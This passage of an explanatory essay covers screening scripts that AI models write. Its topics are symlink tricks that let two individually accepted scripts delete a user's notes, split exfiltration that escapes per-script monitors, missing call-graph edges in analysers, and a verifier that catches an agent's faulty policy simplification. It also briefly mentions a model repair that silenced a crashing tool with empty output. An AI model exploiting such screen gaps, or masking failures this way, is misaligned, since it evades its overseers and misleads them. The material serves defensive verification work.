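create_link("/work/old", target = "/home/ana")

# Script 2
for name in files_in("/work/old"):
    if name ends with ".tmp":
        delete("/work/old/" + name)
```

Script 1 deletes nothing. Script 2 deletes only files in /work, as long as /work/old isn't a link to somewhere else. A screen that examines each script on a disk without links accepts both, but running Script 1 and then Script 2 deletes Ana's notes.

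If the software screens script 2 after script 1 has run, and the screen reads the disk again, the screen will find the link. If scripts can run in any order, the policy can instead include an invariant, such as "No link in /work leads outside it". If the invariant is true at the start and every accepted script preserves it, it is true before every script. The reasoning is the same as for a loop, with one script per iteration. If scripts run at the same time, the invariant must hold at every step. Adding the invariant causes new false alarms, because the screen flags a script that creates a link out of /work only to read a file.

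Checking combinations directly soon takes too much computation. For agent skills, Metere proposes examining every short sequence of operations. With ten permitted kinds of operation and one category for everything else, there are 11⁸ (about 214 million) sequences of eight operations, which a computer can go through. There are about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ sequences of sixteen operations.

Run-time monitors have a similar problem. One script might copy a private file into /work, and another might send the copy to a stranger. A monitor that forbids sending after reading a private file won't stop this if its record of earlier reads is reset for each script.

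### Soundiness

Developers of analysers leave some of these gaps on purpose. Livshits and other researchers wrote in 2015 that they knew of no realistic whole-program analyser that didn't deliberately make unsound choices (*In Defense of Soundiness*). Tools often ignore *reflection*, which lets a program choose a routine by name as it runs, and code that the program generates while running. An analyser could handle both soundly by assuming that they might do anything, but its results would then be too imprecise to use, and the analysis might become too large to finish. Many tools therefore treat code generated at run time as if it did nothing, unless they can work out its text in advance.

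*In Defense of Soundiness* calls an analysis *soundy* if it covers every behaviour of most language features but knowingly ignores a few that experts recognise as difficult. The paper doesn't object to such tools, which many programmers find useful, but argues that developers should list the exceptions and measure their effects. A tool that is "sound except for generated code" offers little assurance if nearly every program generates code at run time, and the paper notes that very few larger JavaScript programs avoid doing so.

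A soundy analyser can still be part of a sound screen if the screen flags every script that uses an ignored feature. This would cause many false alarms on large JavaScript programs, but it may cause few on short model-written scripts, since the software can prompt the model to avoid those features.

But the screen must recognise every use of them. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness* (2026) gives an example in which OPAL, an analyser for Java, overlooks a routine that the program reaches through reflection. OPAL handles only 6 of 16 test cases for reflection and gives the user no sign that anything is missing. The paper proposes adding a warning wherever the analyser can't resolve a call. A screen could then flag any script that produces a warning.

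### What missing calls cost

Analysers of whole programs usually rely on a *call graph*, which records which functions can call which others. If a call is missing from the graph, the analyser may never examine the function behind it. In this script, a word that the program reads determines which function runs:

```
actions = {"keep": keep, "clean": clean}
action = actions[read_word()]
action("/home/ana/notes.tmp")
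```

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tested a call through a table like this one and found it missing from the call graph they built with Joern, an open-source code analyser. A screen that relied on this graph would never examine `clean`, the function that deletes the file.

They then measured the effect on two small Python programs by running them and recording which functions ran. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the graph showed 123 of 134 functions as unreachable, but 113 of those 123 ran. Adding four missing calls to the graph would have made 50 of the 113 reachable. In Sublist3r, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran. Five security warnings concerned functions that the graph showed as unreachable, and all five functions ran. The two programs aren't a representative sample, because the researchers chose programs where Joern's graph disagreed with one made by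 hand.

Samhi and colleagues studied a larger and more typical sample of 1,000 Android apps. They ran each app for five minutes with random inputs and compared the methods (functions) that ran with the call graphs built by 13 analysers. On average, the analysers missed 61% of the methods that ran. The true number of missed methods is probably higher, since the runs covered only 8% of each app's methods on average.

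The more precise methods of building a call graph missed more. For one analyser, FlowDroid, the results on the 126 apps that all 13 tools could handle were:

| How FlowDroid built the graph | Share of the app's methods in the graph | Methods that ran but were missing, per app |
|---|---|---|
| CHA (least precise) | 38% | 1,294 |
| RTA | 24% | 1,499 |
| VTA | 18% | 1,621 |
| SPARK (most precise) | 5% | 1,965 |

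In theory, a more precise call graph leaves out only calls that can't happen, which reduces false alarms without causing misses. Here it also left out calls that did happen, and Samhi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the methods or their implementations were at fault. The developers of five of the tools told the researchers that they weren't surprised and that a sound and complete graph wasn't their goal.

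One remedy is to answer "unknown" where the graph looks incomplete. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried a rule that did this based on a function's name and its surroundings in the graph. It corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r, but none of the five that concerned security warnings. A screen that flags by default would flag each "unknown", but the study had too few correct verdicts to show how many of those flags would be false alarms.

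### Policies that a tool can check exactly

Even with a perfect model of the machine, a screen needs the right policy. Software can now check some policies for mistakes. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a verifier for the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for rules such as who may deploy a program. It is meant partly for rules that AI agents write or change. In one example, a rule allows network ports 80 and 443 only in production, the environment that serves real users, and an agent simplifies it:

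```
Original:    (is_prod and port == 80) or (is_prod and port == 443)
Simplified:   is_prod and port == 80  or  port == 443
```

"And" takes precedence over "or", so the new rule also allows port 443 outside production. The verifier uses a solver to look for an input on which the two rules differ, and it finds this case.

The verifier can also check a rule against a separate statement of what must never happen. In another example, the statement requires the rule to refuse any request that has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator. The verifier finds that the rule would still admit a privileged program to production. A person can write the statement once, and a model can revise the rule as often as necessary.

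Google says every violation the verifier reports is real. The verifier returns "Inconclusive" when a possible violation depends on a function it has no model for. This avoids false reports of violations, but a screen that flags by default would still have to flag these cases. The verifier also limits how deeply it analyses nested data, and users can adjust that limit to control how much computation the analysis takes. Google's announcement contains examples but no measurements.

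The deletion policy could take the same form:

```
Rule:     allow a deletion if its path starts with "/work/"
          and ends with ".tmp"
Assume:   the path does not start with "/work/"
Assert:   the rule refuses the deletion
```

A solver can prove the assertion for every possible file path, but the proof covers only the text of the path, not the file it leads to. If /work/old is a link to /home/ana, the rule still allows deleting /work/old/notes.tmp, which deletes /home/ana/notes.tmp.

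### Harm and what the user meant

Some policies can't be written as rules about a program's operations. Suppose two users ask a model to clear old files off their disks, and each has a file called /work/thesis.tmp that nobody has opened for a year. For one user it is rubbish, but for the other it is the only copy of a thesis. If the scripts and disks are identical, a screen that examines only these must give both users the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. More analysis time can't help, because the missing information is in neither the script nor the disk.

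"Do no harm" has the same problem, since the harm depends on what the file is worth to somebody. Ordinary requests are often just as vague. Trail of Bits gives the example "fix the authentication bug", which leaves open what counts as the bug and what a correct repair would look like. Even with a proof, users must still check that the specification is what they wanted, according to *SMTChecker and Formal Verification*, part of the documentation for Solidity, a language used to write Ethereum contracts.

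Supporters of verification answer that a narrow policy still rules out specific kinds of damage. If the screen and its model are right, no accepted script will delete anything in /home/ana, even if the language model misunderstood the request or was malicious. The same holds for the lists of declared operations that Metere proposes for agent skills. His policy, *capability containment*, covers even requests that the software refuses, and it can be checked without defining harm.

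Critics reply that the damage these policies rule out may not be the main risk. A skill that declares file reading and network access can send private files to a stranger without violating capability containment. Claude's repair, which left the crashing tool with empty output, also used no forbidden operation.

The strength of each argument depends on how much of the actual damage the policy covers. Suppose 100 of a company's scripts would do damage in a year, 30 by deleting files outside /work and 70 by deleting the wrong files inside it. A sound screen for the /work policy would stop all 30 that delete files outside /work. A language-model judge that caught 60% of each kind would stop 60 scripts but miss 12 of those 30. Together they would stop 72, and the other 28 would damage only files in /work. If 90 of the 100 deleted files outside /work, the sound screen alone would stop 90, and the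 judge would still stop only 60.
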